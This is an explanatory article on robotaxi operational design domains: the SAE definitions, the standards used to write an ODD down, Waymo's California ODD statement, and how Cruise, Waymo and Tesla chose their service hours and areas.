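# Operational design domains for robotaxis: where and when they may drive, and how the limits are disclosed

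## What an operational design domain is

A robotaxi is a car without a human driver that paying customers can summon on demand, and no robotaxi service will take a customer everywhere. Suppose someone in San Francisco opens a robotaxi app at eleven on a foggy night and asks for a ride to a beach house thirty miles down the coast, and the app offers no car. There are several possible reasons. The engineers may never have designed the car for dense fog at highway speed. They may have done so, but the state has not authorized the company to carry passengers on that highway. The company may have its permit but see too little business on the coast to serve it. Or it may serve the coast on most nights but have closed the route to its cars on this one.

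An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, including geography, road type, speed, weather and time of day. Riders mostly notice the geographic limits, because the app outlines them on a map. Nearly all claims about a driverless car, such as that it crashes less than human drivers do or that nobody needs to watch it, hold only inside its ODD, if they hold at all.

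Robotaxis run "only in some cities" (Domonoske and Schmitz, *Are robotaxis finally here?*, NPR, August 2026). The largest American operator is Waymo. *Regulating Robotaxis*, by Smith and Wansley, reports that early in 2026 Waymo was providing over 400,000 trips a week in Atlanta, Austin, San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Miami, and was promising more cities. The other main operators include Amazon's Zoox and, in China, Baidu's Apollo Go.

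### The definition

SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, sets out the levels of driving automation and related terms in its document J3016. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

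SAE gives the example of a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another example is a truck that collects parts from a sea port and takes them to a distribution center 30 miles away. Its ODD consists of the port, the roads on the prescribed route, and daytime.

An ODD covers only the conditions that engineers designed a feature to operate in, so coping with a snowstorm does not make snow part of a car's ODD. SAE says that a feature has one ODD, however many variables it includes, and that the feature operates as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. A car built for city streets in light rain is therefore outside its ODD on a dry freeway or on a city street in a blizzard.

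Weather and lane markings can change during a trip, and SAE does not count every such change as an exit from the ODD. It gives the example of a highway driving system that requires visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they have worn away. The system can continue briefly by using its map or following the car ahead, but if the lines stay missing for longer, it has to hand over to a person.

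The term "operational design domain" (ODD) is newer than the levels of driving automation. The original edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms* (2014) used "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) introduced "operational design domain" and preferred it for most of those uses. By 2021 SAE was advising against calling the ODD a "driving mode" because that name leaves out many of the relevant conditions. That seems right, since time of day, for example, is a condition but not a type of driving.

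California has since written the term into regulation, in rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on April 28, 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026). Section 227.02 of the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* follows SAE's definition almost word for word, but it covers only systems that do all of the driving, while SAE's also covers features as modest as adaptive cruise control. California's list also omits the word "geographical". The omission probably changes little, since both lists are open-ended, but SAE's text is the clearest authority for treating a map boundary as part of the ODD.

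### Who drives, and what happens when the car cannot

The rest of the vocabulary describes who does what during a trip. The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does in real time: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning maneuvers and signaling. It excludes choosing a destination or deciding when to travel. The app's refusal of the trip to the beach house was therefore a dispatch decision, made before the driving task began.

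An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform that whole task on a sustained basis, whether or not its ODD is limited. *Fallback* is SAE's term for the response required when the system breaks down or the car leaves its ODD. Either a person takes over driving, or the person or the ADS brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

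The minimal risk condition depends on the failure and the road. The ADS may steer onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, or it may stop in its lane. "Minimal" means the least risk available in the circumstances, which can still be considerable for a car stopped in traffic. SAE also allows an ADS to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs the fallback, since a car that crosses its boundary on a freeway still needs somewhere safe to stop.

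*Remote assistance* means that a person outside the vehicle gives the ADS information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In another, the vehicle comes upon unannounced roadworks inside its ODD, and the assistant supplies a new path around them. In both cases the ADS keeps doing all the steering and braking.

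A person who steers or brakes from a distance is a *remote driver*, and SAE does not count remote driving as automation. California makes the same distinction between its "remote assistant" and its "remote driver". If a service sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, SAE would class it as Level 3 even when the front seats are empty. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) describes these remote-support terms as among the main additions to the 2021 edition.

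### Levels 2 to 5

SAE's levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5, sort driving systems by how they divide the work between the person and the machine. Arguments about robotaxis involve levels 2 through 5.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback | Limited ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human driver, while the system steers and controls speed | The human driver | Yes |
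| 3 | The ADS | A person who must respond when the system alerts them | Yes |
| 4 | The ADS | The ADS | Yes |
| 5 | The ADS | The ADS | No |

People most often misunderstand the step from Level 2 to Level 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, gives a usable rule: someone who is expected to pay attention is still driving, however much the car is helping. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must be ready to take over when the system issues an alert, after which it can keep driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4 the person is a passenger and can be asleep.

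SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026) has new one-line summaries of the levels. The summary for Level 4 is automated driving "under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these summaries are not the definitions. The April 2021 edition still matters in California because the state's regulation cites it by date.

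The manufacturer assigns a car's automation level, and SAE accepts that no practical test or set of tests could conclusively verify it. The level describes design intent, so a car designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel. "Level 4" in a press release therefore does not establish whether the driver's seat will be empty. That depends on whether the service currently relies on driver supervision.

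### A level is not a size

The level also doesn't show how wide a range of conditions the car can handle. SAE International treats the division of work and the range of conditions as independent, but combined them into one scale for simplicity. Below Level 5, the scale reflects only the division of work. SAE's examples of Level 4 include a vehicle that follows a pre-defined route around a university campus and a ride-hailing car that serves customers throughout a geofenced area, meaning one with a boundary drawn on a digital map. A shuttle that runs up and down one street and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be Level 4, with neither ranked higher. SAE rejects fractional levels such as 4.7.

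By this reasoning, Level 4 systems have existed for decades, and SAE gives the example of people movers and airport shuttles on enclosed courses. Barriers keep everyone else out and little unexpected happens, so full automation is comparatively easy. A Level 3 system in mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem, despite its lower number. SAE therefore says that describing a feature accurately requires both its level and its ODD, a pair it calls a *usage specification*.

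Level 5 is the exception, because its definition specifies how broad the ODD must be. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in all road conditions, that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. It has no design limits on weather, hours or geography. It may still have to pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, as a human driver would. A Level 4 service that keeps adding cities expands its ODD but stays at Level 4 as long as any design limit remains.

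### Four sets of conditions

SAE's term covers what the system is designed for. The refused trip to the beach house shows that this is only one of the limits on a working service, and much confusion about robotaxis comes from running the limits together. It helps to separate four sets of conditions, each normally inside the one before:

- **D**, the conditions the system is designed for, which is the ODD in SAE's sense.
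- **A**, the approved domain: the part of D that a regulator has authorized, where authorization is required.
- **S**, the service area and service hours: the part of A in which the company sells rides.
- **N**, what is open now: the part of S that remains after any live restriction, such as a closure during a storm.

In symbols, N ⊆ S ⊆ A ⊆ D. A driverless trip may run only if the whole route, including the speed, weather and hour at each point, lies in all four sets. A pickup and a drop-off can both be well inside the service area while the only sensible road between them leaves it.

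Checking N alone is enough only if the nesting holds, and companies and regulators have to maintain it, so all four are worth checking. A company can start selling rides in a district before its permit covers that district, or a mapping error can leave open a street that nobody meant to include. Conditions can also change during a trip that began properly. If fog rolls in halfway down the coast, the car may be outside N, or outside D as well, and only the second case calls for the fallback.

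The limits of an ODD do not necessarily match what the system can do. In a footnote to its discussion of the ODD, SAE notes that the limits may reflect business considerations unrelated to technology, such as revenue potential and risk management. If a system's ODD stops at a certain highway, an outsider cannot conclude that the car is unable to drive on it. A company that sells rides in a neighborhood is asserting that the system can handle it, but that assertion needs separate evidence.

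California has the most explicit version of A. The California DMV bars a manufacturer from deploying an autonomous vehicle on public roads, beyond permitted testing, until the department has approved its application. For driverless testing and for deployment, the manufacturer's *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, must address the ODD. The state can also restrict N. Emergency officials can send a message marking out an "avoidance area", and the manufacturer must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. During a fire, for example, officials can keep the fleet off a street that the car is designed for, the regulator has approved and the company normally serves.

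Some places have no approval layer of this kind, so A drops out and three sets remain. Arizona looks like the closest American case. Smith and Wansley contrast California's robotaxi-specific regulations with Arizona's decision to apply its existing ride-hailing rules. They also note that American manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, whereas Europe checks vehicles before they reach the market. Without an approval layer, the company still has to decide what its system is designed for and keep its cars within those limits, but no regulator reviews that decision before the cars carry passengers.

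## Writing the limits down

Engineers can't test a system against its ODD, and a regulator can't approve it, until the ODD is in writing. A description such as "city streets in decent weather, not too late" would not settle whether a car should have been on a particular street in drizzle at 11:40 p.m. Since 2020, several organizations have published vocabularies for writing descriptions that an outsider could check.

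### Three vocabularies

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group whose members included Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's self-driving unit, published its lexicon in April 2020. AVSC (2020) is aimed at fleets of Level 4 vehicles and recommends working from the bottom up. The developer picks actual streets and maps them, records what is there (tunnels, school zones, dips that flood), tests the system on those streets to find what it must avoid, and then writes the description. AVSC advises against starting from a class of road, such as "minor arterials", because highway engineers apply those classes subjectively and inconsistently.

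The British Standards Institution (BSI) followed in August 2020 with a specification called PAS 1883. Its technical author began with general attributes rather than particular streets. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, sorts them into three groups:

- Scenery is everything that does not move: road types, lane widths, surfaces, junctions, bridges, roadworks.
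- Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air such as fog and smoke, light, and the radio and satellite links the vehicle may depend on.
- Dynamic elements are the other traffic, including pedestrians and animals, and the vehicle itself, chiefly its speed.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) based its own standard, ISO 34503, on this scheme. ISO (2023) kept the three groups, gave air temperature, which Khastgir had left optional, its own heading, and added rules on how to phrase an ODD. BSI then rewrote its specification as *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard. AVSC's lexicon covers much of the same ground under seven headings. One is for roadside objects that are neither fixed nor moving, such as trashcans, which appear regularly but with a slightly different outline each time.

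People often call these schemes "ODD taxonomies", but *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) fairly objects that a taxonomy classifies conditions any vehicle could encounter, while an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever engineers change the sensors or the design. Two companies can therefore fill in the same ISO headings for the same city and arrive at different but correct ODDs.

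### Numbers instead of adjectives

People are less likely to disagree about a rate of rainfall than about whether rain is heavy. Khastgir and AVSC define the lower bands almost identically, with light rain below 2.5 millimeters an hour and moderate rain up to 7.6. AVSC calls anything above that heavy, while Khastgir suggests further divisions at 50 and 100 millimeters an hour, with "cloudburst" as the top band.

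Khastgir also requires the writer to state the period and area over which a rainfall rate applies. If rain falls at 30 millimeters an hour for ten minutes and the next fifty minutes are dry, the hourly average is 5 millimeters, which counts as moderate, even though a car on the road during those ten minutes was in heavy rain.

Precise thresholds can also be wrong. Khastgir defines daytime as more than 2,000 lux and night as less than 1 lux, with low light in between. AVSC's table of typical light levels lists an overcast day at about 1,075 lux, so a company that limited its cars to daytime and used Khastgir's definition would have to take them off the road in heavy cloud, even at noon. Units can cause errors too. One worked example in PAS 1883 allows curves with a radius of less than 1/500 of a meter, or two millimeters. Khastgir presumably meant curves with a radius of at least 500 meters.

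ISO and AVSC use thresholds for different purposes. ISO wants objective boundaries, so that a tester can place any scenario inside the ODD, outside it or on its edge. AVSC treats a label such as "moderate rain" as a proxy for how much the rain and other conditions together obstruct the sensors. The label gives riders a reasonable idea of when the service will run, but it does not commit the vehicle to measuring rainfall. AVSC warns that such terms may be unsuitable for judging afterward how the system should have behaved, which leaves an outsider with no way to tell whether a car broke its limits. ISO's approach seems better for an ODD that a regulator will rely on. How the vehicle detects that it has crossed a threshold is a separate engineering problem.

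### When the list is silent

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, call an ODD definition *restrictive* if only the listed conditions are inside the ODD, and *permissive* if everything is inside except the listed exclusions. A condition that the definition doesn't mention is therefore inside the ODD only if the definition is permissive.

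AVSC's own example leaves some conditions unclassified. It describes an invented service in downtown Detroit, limited to daylight and 35 mph, in a table with one column for conditions explicitly inside the ODD and another for those explicitly outside. Light rain and light snow are inside. Mist and the densest category of fog, with visibility under 200 feet, are outside. Moderate rain and fog with visibility between 200 and 800 feet appear in neither column. A restrictive reading, which treats unlisted conditions as outside the ODD, would keep the cars parked in that fog, while a permissive reading would let them drive. The restrictive reading is the safer default, because if a condition is forgotten, the company loses some rides instead of exposing people to a system that engineers never tested in that condition.

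Khastgir's rule is that a broad category named in an ODD includes everything within it. An ODD that includes "roundabouts" therefore covers double roundabouts and mini-roundabouts, with and without traffic signals, whether or not the writer thought of them.

### Conditions in combination

A checklist with one line per attribute does not show which combinations of conditions are unsafe. For example, a hypothetical system might drive safely in rain, at 65 mph or at night, but not under all three conditions at once.

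| Rain | 65 mph | Night | Inside the ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

A checklist would have "yes" beside rain, 65 mph and night, so it would allow the car to drive when all three occur together, which is the one unsafe case. Testing the attributes in pairs would not reveal the problem, because every pair is safe. The checklist's author could remove the unsafe case by prohibiting driving in rain, but that would also rule out three safe combinations.

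A conditional rule can limit combinations of conditions, such as no driving at 65 mph in rain after dark. Khastgir gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 mph in the dry but only 40 mph in rain, and observes that a written description can express such dependencies where a tabular checklist may not. SAE's principle that every variable must meet its criterion still holds, but the criterion for speed now depends on the rain and the time of day. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations, too many to list row by row, so the quality of an ODD depends a good deal on whether its writers found the combinations that matter.

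### Specifications a computer can check

Copying an ODD by hand from one form to another can lose details. PAS 1883 includes the ODD for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park both as a checklist and as text. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text allows both without mentioning depth.

ASAM, an association that maintains standards for automotive simulation and testing, has tried to fix this with a common format, OpenODD 1.0.0, which it released in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). OpenODD is a data model that engineers can express in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in spreadsheets or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and they can translate an ODD from one to another. It has rules for including and excluding conditions, and it can also describe a vehicle's surroundings at a given moment, for comparison with the ODD. Andreas Richter,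 an engineering program manager at Volkswagen, called it "taxonomy-agnostic" at a 2026 ASAM seminar, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported, so a company can use ISO's attributes or its own.

Skoglund and colleagues wrote ISO's attributes in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuration files. Their template holds each attribute, its legal range and sometimes a default value. Users fill in the template for a particular system, and the software won't produce an ODD that breaks a rule. In their demonstration, the template caps speed limits at 30, and a limit of 31 produces an error message that includes the value. The side of the road has no default, so the user has to choose left or right.

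This catches writing mistakes, but only testing can establish that 30 was the right upper limit. Defaults are risky because each one puts a limit into the ODD that nobody chose for that vehicle, so Skoglund and colleagues advise setting the safety-critical values explicitly. They rate their own proposal as only partly meeting three of their eight criteria: human readability, management of safety requirements, and support for running tests.

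The language used to write an ODD can also change after the ODD is written. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) proposes tying every ODD description to a single version of that language. Otherwise, an ODD that includes "all urban roads" could expand if a committee added another type of road to the urban category.

### Waymo's statement, field by field

Companies do not have to write this way in public. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* describes its California domain in six fields of ordinary prose, with a map. The DMV most recently approved the domain on November 21, 2025. The document applies to both models in Waymo's fleet there, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai. The descriptions are the same as in the application that the DMV approved in March 2025, but the map is different.

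Under *roadway type*, Waymo includes every type of road and area accessible to ride-hailing and delivery services, such as freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways. Under *speed range*, it includes "all speed limits". This refers to posted limits, so a car may use a 65 mph freeway, but the phrase does not specify how fast the car will drive there. Under *time of day*, it includes all times of day and night.

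*Weather* is the only one of these fields with an exclusion. Waymo includes all rain, fog and other conditions, but does not currently allow driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway. It does not define "widespread". Falling snow that does not settle is inside the domain, and an isolated patch of ice apparently is too. The exclusion applies only to cars without a driver, so a car with a trained driver aboard may go out in the snow. Waymo adds that its system tends to slow down as fog thickens or rain increases, but these conditions remain inside the domain.

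Under *dynamic operating parameters*, Waymo reserves the right to change the limits for some or all of its cars at various times, for example for certain hours, road features or weather. If a car meets conditions outside the parameters in force, the system is supposed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. In the terms used earlier, the other fields describe the approved domain, A, and this one lets Waymo set the service area, S, and any live restrictions, N, as tightly as it likes within A.

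The last field, *geographic area*, refers to the map, and Waymo keeps the same freedom to adjust it. The company describes its technology as "highly transferable" to new places, but commits to a validation process before starting driverless operation in any of them.

None of the written fields contains a measured threshold, and there is no field for moving traffic, roadworks or connectivity. Part of the reason is probably that the fields closely follow an older version of California's definition, which Waymo quotes in a footnote. That definition lists geographic area, roadway type, speed range and environmental conditions. Without the map and the snow clause, the statement would come close to describing a Level 5 system.

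### A narrower domain in the same fields

The same six fields can describe a much narrower ODD. For example, a small company might want to drive people home from a theater district in the evening.

| Field | Invented evening service |
|---|---|
| Roadway type | Paved city streets with posted limits up to 35 mph. No freeways or rail crossings. Parking lots only at pickup points marked on the map. |
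| Speed range | Vehicle speed up to 35 mph, or up to 25 mph when rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h. |
| Weather | Rain up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the nearest company gauge. Visibility of at least 400 m. Gusts up to 15 m/s. No snow, ice or standing water on the road. |
| Time of day | 6 p.m. to 1 a.m., in any light from full sun to darkness. |
| Dynamic operating parameters | The company may tighten any limit at any time. It may not loosen one. |
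| Geographic area | The mapped streets, about five square miles, without the blocks around the hospital. River Road, which has no street lights, is closed after sunset in any rain. |

A final rule makes the definition restrictive: whatever the table does not include is outside the ODD.

The time field needs its second half because the light at a given hour changes with the season. At 6 p.m. the car may be driving west into a low sun in June or in the dark in December. The speed field and the River Road rule are conditional for the reason shown in the truth table.

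Suppose it is raining at 5 millimeters an hour at 9:30 one evening, and a customer asks for a trip whose quickest route follows River Road. The company may accept the trip, but the car has to take another route and stay at or below 25 mph. Anyone with the gauge record, the map and the car's log could check afterward whether it did. In the same rain, every road on Waymo's map would be inside its domain, and whether cars were driving on them would depend on operating parameters that the statement leaves out.

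### How much an "all conditions" statement tells a reader

A statement like Waymo's arguably excludes almost nothing and so informs almost nobody. AVSC argues that the manufacturer has to describe the ODD specifically enough for customers, regulators and road operators, because outsiders cannot discover a system's complete ODD by testing it. A city official planning for winter storms learns little from "all rain". The clause on dynamic parameters makes the statement even less informative, because Waymo could suspend service in every shower without contradicting it.

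The reply is that a capable system has a broad domain, which can be described accurately in few words. If Waymo's cars can drive in any rain, a limit of 7.6 millimeters an hour would be false, and its only purpose would be to make the document look rigorous. Nobody expects a taxi company to publish a rainfall limit for its drivers. A broad description also commits Waymo to everything it covers. Under Khastgir's rule about broad categories, "all rain" includes a cloudburst. PAS 1883 does not bind Waymo, but the ordinary meaning of "all rain" also includes a cloudburst. If one of its cars has an accident in a cloudburst, Waymo will find it hard to argue that the car was not designed for that rain.

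Both sides have a point, since they have different readers in mind. The broad statement is useful to someone asking what Waymo is responsible for, but nearly useless to someone asking whether a car will come tonight. Publishing the operating parameters in force would help the second reader, while giving the ODD false precision would not.

Even then the reader would know only where the cars may drive. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, argue that an ODD does not specify what a system must be able to do inside it. They propose pairing conditions with a behavior and a pass mark, such as a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second target gap. A few requirements like this would make "all rain" much more informative.

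A more basic objection, to the evening service's limits as much as to Waymo's, is that any such list is probably incomplete. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik draw on their experience of many projects to make long lists of what an autonomous vehicle might have to deal with, including blue stop signs, lanes that change direction by time of day, special traffic rules for hurricane evacuations, street dining and funeral processions. They call the result "almost certainly incomplete". ISO also accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet where it operates. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), Ryan and McDermid note that such descriptions rest on human ideas of what varies, and that developers use them to shape data collection and testing. An attribute that nobody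 thought to list is therefore likely to be missing from the test program as well.

The restrictive rule does not solve the problem for the evening service. The service's table never mentions pedestrians, so on a literal reading any street with a pedestrian on it is outside the ODD, and the service could not run. Readers sensibly assume that ordinary things are included, but then the rule no longer settles whether something unusual is inside the ODD.

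Combinations add to the difficulty. Koopman and Fratrik treat conditions, objects and events, the vehicle's own maneuvers, and faults as four dimensions, and say developers must either rule out each combination or make sure the system can handle it. They warn that some combinations may be dangerous even when engineers have addressed each factor separately. In a large fleet, even rare combinations can occur regularly. At Waymo's 400,000 trips a week, something that happens once in a million trips happens about every two and a half weeks.

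Koopman and Fratrik still consider the lists useful, because they keep developers from overlooking problems that somebody else already knows about. A limited ODD shortens the lists. The evening service, for example, never has to merge onto a freeway. Waymo has taken on nearly the whole list and limits its service mainly by geographic boundary. Koopman wrote when presenting the paper that making validation tractable takes far more than geofencing. For conditions that remain unlisted, ISO asks developers to build in a fallback for when the vehicle leaves its ODD. The fallback works only if the system detects that the vehicle has left, and the system has no threshold for detecting a condition that nobody wrote down.

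## Choosing service hours and areas

A written ODD sets the outer limits of a service, but the company decides how much of that range to open first. Two companies chose almost opposite hours. In June 2022 Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, received permission to sell driverless rides in San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In September 2026 Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stopped running at 10 p.m.

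Safety was a reason given for both schedules. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services in the state, approved Cruise's hours, and its *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) lists "lower-traffic, overnight hours" among the facts that limited the risk. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the main obstacle to later hours was pets that are hard to see, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

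Late at night, a robotaxi encounters fewer pedestrians and other vehicles but has less light to detect them. Which effect matters more depends partly on its sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, which need contrast between an object and its background. Cruise's cars also carried lidar, which works in the dark because it measures distance with its own laser pulses.

### What sets the first limits

Traffic affects both the chance of a crash and the harm a breakdown does. The CPUC singled out pickups and drop-offs because passengers who get out in a travel lane are standing among moving vehicles. When Cruise later asked for daytime hours, San Francisco's transport agencies pointed out that a car blocking a light-rail line at rush hour delays far more people than one that stalls in the middle of the night.

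Weather limits mostly follow from the sensors and the road surface. According to the CPUC, Cruise's 2022 permit ruled out driving in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow. Fog is less predictable than nightfall and can arrive mid-trip, which gives a cautious company a reason to avoid foggy districts altogether.

Local features can rule out particular streets. San Francisco has more than 400 light-rail crossings with only passive controls such as stop or yield signs, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). A car has to recognize each one and predict what the train will do. Cruise's first service avoided streets with light rail and crossed tracks only where a sign or signal controlled when the rail vehicle had to yield.

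Fleet size also limits service. If *N* idle cars are spread at random over *A* square miles, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest car is about ½√(*A*/*N*). With 25 idle cars in 100 square miles, that distance is one mile. If the company quadruples the area and adds no cars, the distance becomes two miles, so the average wait doubles. To restore the old wait, the company needs four times as many idle cars. According to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla had 34 cars for its enlarged Houston area in October 2026, and some of those would have been busy or charging at any given time.

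Limits on the service area that come from depots and staffing are harder to classify as safety or business decisions. An electric fleet needs chargers close to its riders, since the company earns nothing on a trip to the charger. It also needs people who can deal with a stuck car. The CPUC noted that a car that stops in a bad place remains a hazard until someone moves it remotely or collects it in person. Staff take longer to reach a distant suburb, so a company might leave it out for both cost and safety reasons.

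Regulatory approval also affects the choice. In 2022 the CPUC found Cruise's passenger protections reasonable for the service it proposed, but warned that they might not be enough if the scale or scope changed. A company that applies to operate only on quiet streets at quiet hours has less to prove, and it builds a driving record that it can use in its next application.

### From mapping to paying passengers

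Waymo took about a year to go from its first test cars in Denver to its first public passengers. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Waymo started testing and collecting three-dimensional data on the city's streets in September 2025, and that some of the cars had a Waymo employee in the driver's seat who was not driving. That employee can take over when the car makes a mistake, so this is the safest stage to find out that the software misreads a local junction.

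Waymo also sent cars out with nobody inside. An empty car has no passenger to injure, though it still endangers other people on the road. Empty trips also test things that supervised trips cannot, such as whether the system can stop safely on its own and whether remote staff can get the car moving again.

Employees rode next, and by late August 2026 they had been using the cars for more than a month. Passengers test parts of the service that empty cars can't, such as finding the vehicle at a crowded curb or asking for help. Waymo drew the Denver boundary itself, including most of the city and apparently part of neighboring Glendale.

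Waymo announced on September 2 that it was gradually opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to the public, after tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A gradual opening lets the company control how many trips it runs while it learns how the public uses the cars.

Waymo's service in San Diego expanded in stages, and its approved domain was much larger than its service area throughout. In August the CPUC approved a Waymo expansion covering the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, all areas that the DMV had already approved. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Waymo would expand gradually and concentrate on San Diego first. By October 14 anyone in San Diego could use the app,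 according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across San Diego and four other markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By mid-November the San Diego service area had grown by 80% and reached La Jolla, Clairemont and University City, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026).

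Companies take these steps in different orders. Motional, which Hyundai controls, carried paying Uber customers in Las Vegas from March 2026 with a person behind the wheel, and removed that person on December 2, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). It therefore learned about real passengers before its public service went driverless. Zoox's vehicle has no driver's seat or steering wheel, so it needs a different vehicle for any testing with a conventional safety driver.

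### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise applied to the CPUC in November 2021 for permission to charge for rides in driverless cars, and on June 2, 2022 it received the state's first such permit. Its cars could serve selected San Francisco streets outside the dense downtown core from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and in fair weather. Cruise had proposed these limits itself, in line with the domain the DMV had approved. It also proposed a fleet of up to 30 cars.

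Cruise needed a new passenger safety plan and the CPUC's approval to change its operating hours, geography, road types, speeds or weather conditions. Adding cars did not automatically require either. San Francisco, Los Angeles, Oakland and Sacramento had asked the commission to review any growth beyond 30 cars, arguing that a larger fleet would cause more of the existing pickup and drop-off problems. The CPUC agreed that fleet size could matter, but left Cruise to discuss with commission staff whether a particular increase needed review.

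City agencies also objected that the service left out the neighborhoods San Francisco designates as Equity Priority Communities. Cruise replied that it planned to cover the whole city eventually, and the commission found that the company had no obligation to serve particular places. Starting on quiet streets may be sensible, but it delays any benefits for people who live elsewhere.

In December 2022 Cruise asked to extend its paid driverless service to all of San Francisco, at any hour and at up to 35 mph. The existing restrictions to night hours and certain streets applied only to rides that were both paid and driverless. The CPUC explained that Cruise could already carry passengers without a safety driver anywhere in the city at any time if the rides were free. It could also charge for daytime rides with a safety driver aboard.

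San Francisco opposed the extension. Between May 29 and December 31, 2022, people calling 911 reported 92 unplanned stops by automated vehicles, most of them Cruise's. The city described cars that blocked buses and light rail, drove into an emergency scene and ran over a fire hose. It asked the commission to keep paid service out of downtown and out of peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps.

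The CPUC called these incidents concerning but declined to add limits, mainly because the DMV has authority over whether the vehicles can drive safely and had approved the whole city at all hours. The commission also pointed to Cruise's record of five collisions under the driverless permit, none with injuries. On August 10, 2023, it voted 3–1 to allow both Cruise and Waymo to offer paid service at all hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), and the city filed motions to halt both decisions. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) gave Waymo the same hours and city-wide area as Cruise.

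Cruise still ran more cars at night than by day that August, about 300 compared with 100, California Globe reported. The all-day service ended in October, when the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

The city's argument seems to me stronger than its reception suggests. A vehicle can be able to drive at 5 p.m. and still do more damage if it stalls then than at a quieter hour, and the commission's division of labor left nobody clearly responsible for weighing that difference.

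### Telling safety limits from business limits

Like an ODD, a service area can reflect business as well as engineering considerations. Outsiders usually see only the limit and whatever explanation the company offers, but a few observations can help them judge which reasons are more likely.

Service hours can be judged partly by whether they follow the hazard they are meant to limit. On October 3, 2026, when Musk blamed poorly visible pets for Tesla's hours, the sun set in Austin at about 7:15 p.m. With a 10 p.m. closing time, the cars had already been driving in the dark for nearly three hours each evening. A limit aimed at darkness would move with the sunset. A fixed closing time has some value because it reduces the miles driven in the dark, but the hazard remains between sunset and closing.

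Tesla has changed its Austin closing time several times. The service opened in June 2025, running from 6 a.m. to midnight, and Tesla later moved closing to 10 p.m. Musk's announcement moved it to 11 p.m., and Potter concluded that the extra hour appeared to be as much risk as Tesla would accept. Within three weeks the closing time was 1 a.m., and Tesla had added the Circuit of the Americas racetrack in time for the Formula 1 race, according to Rockweew's *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (2026). Sina's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车美国7城运营至凌晨2点* (2026) reports that Tesla was running until 2 a.m. by November 1.

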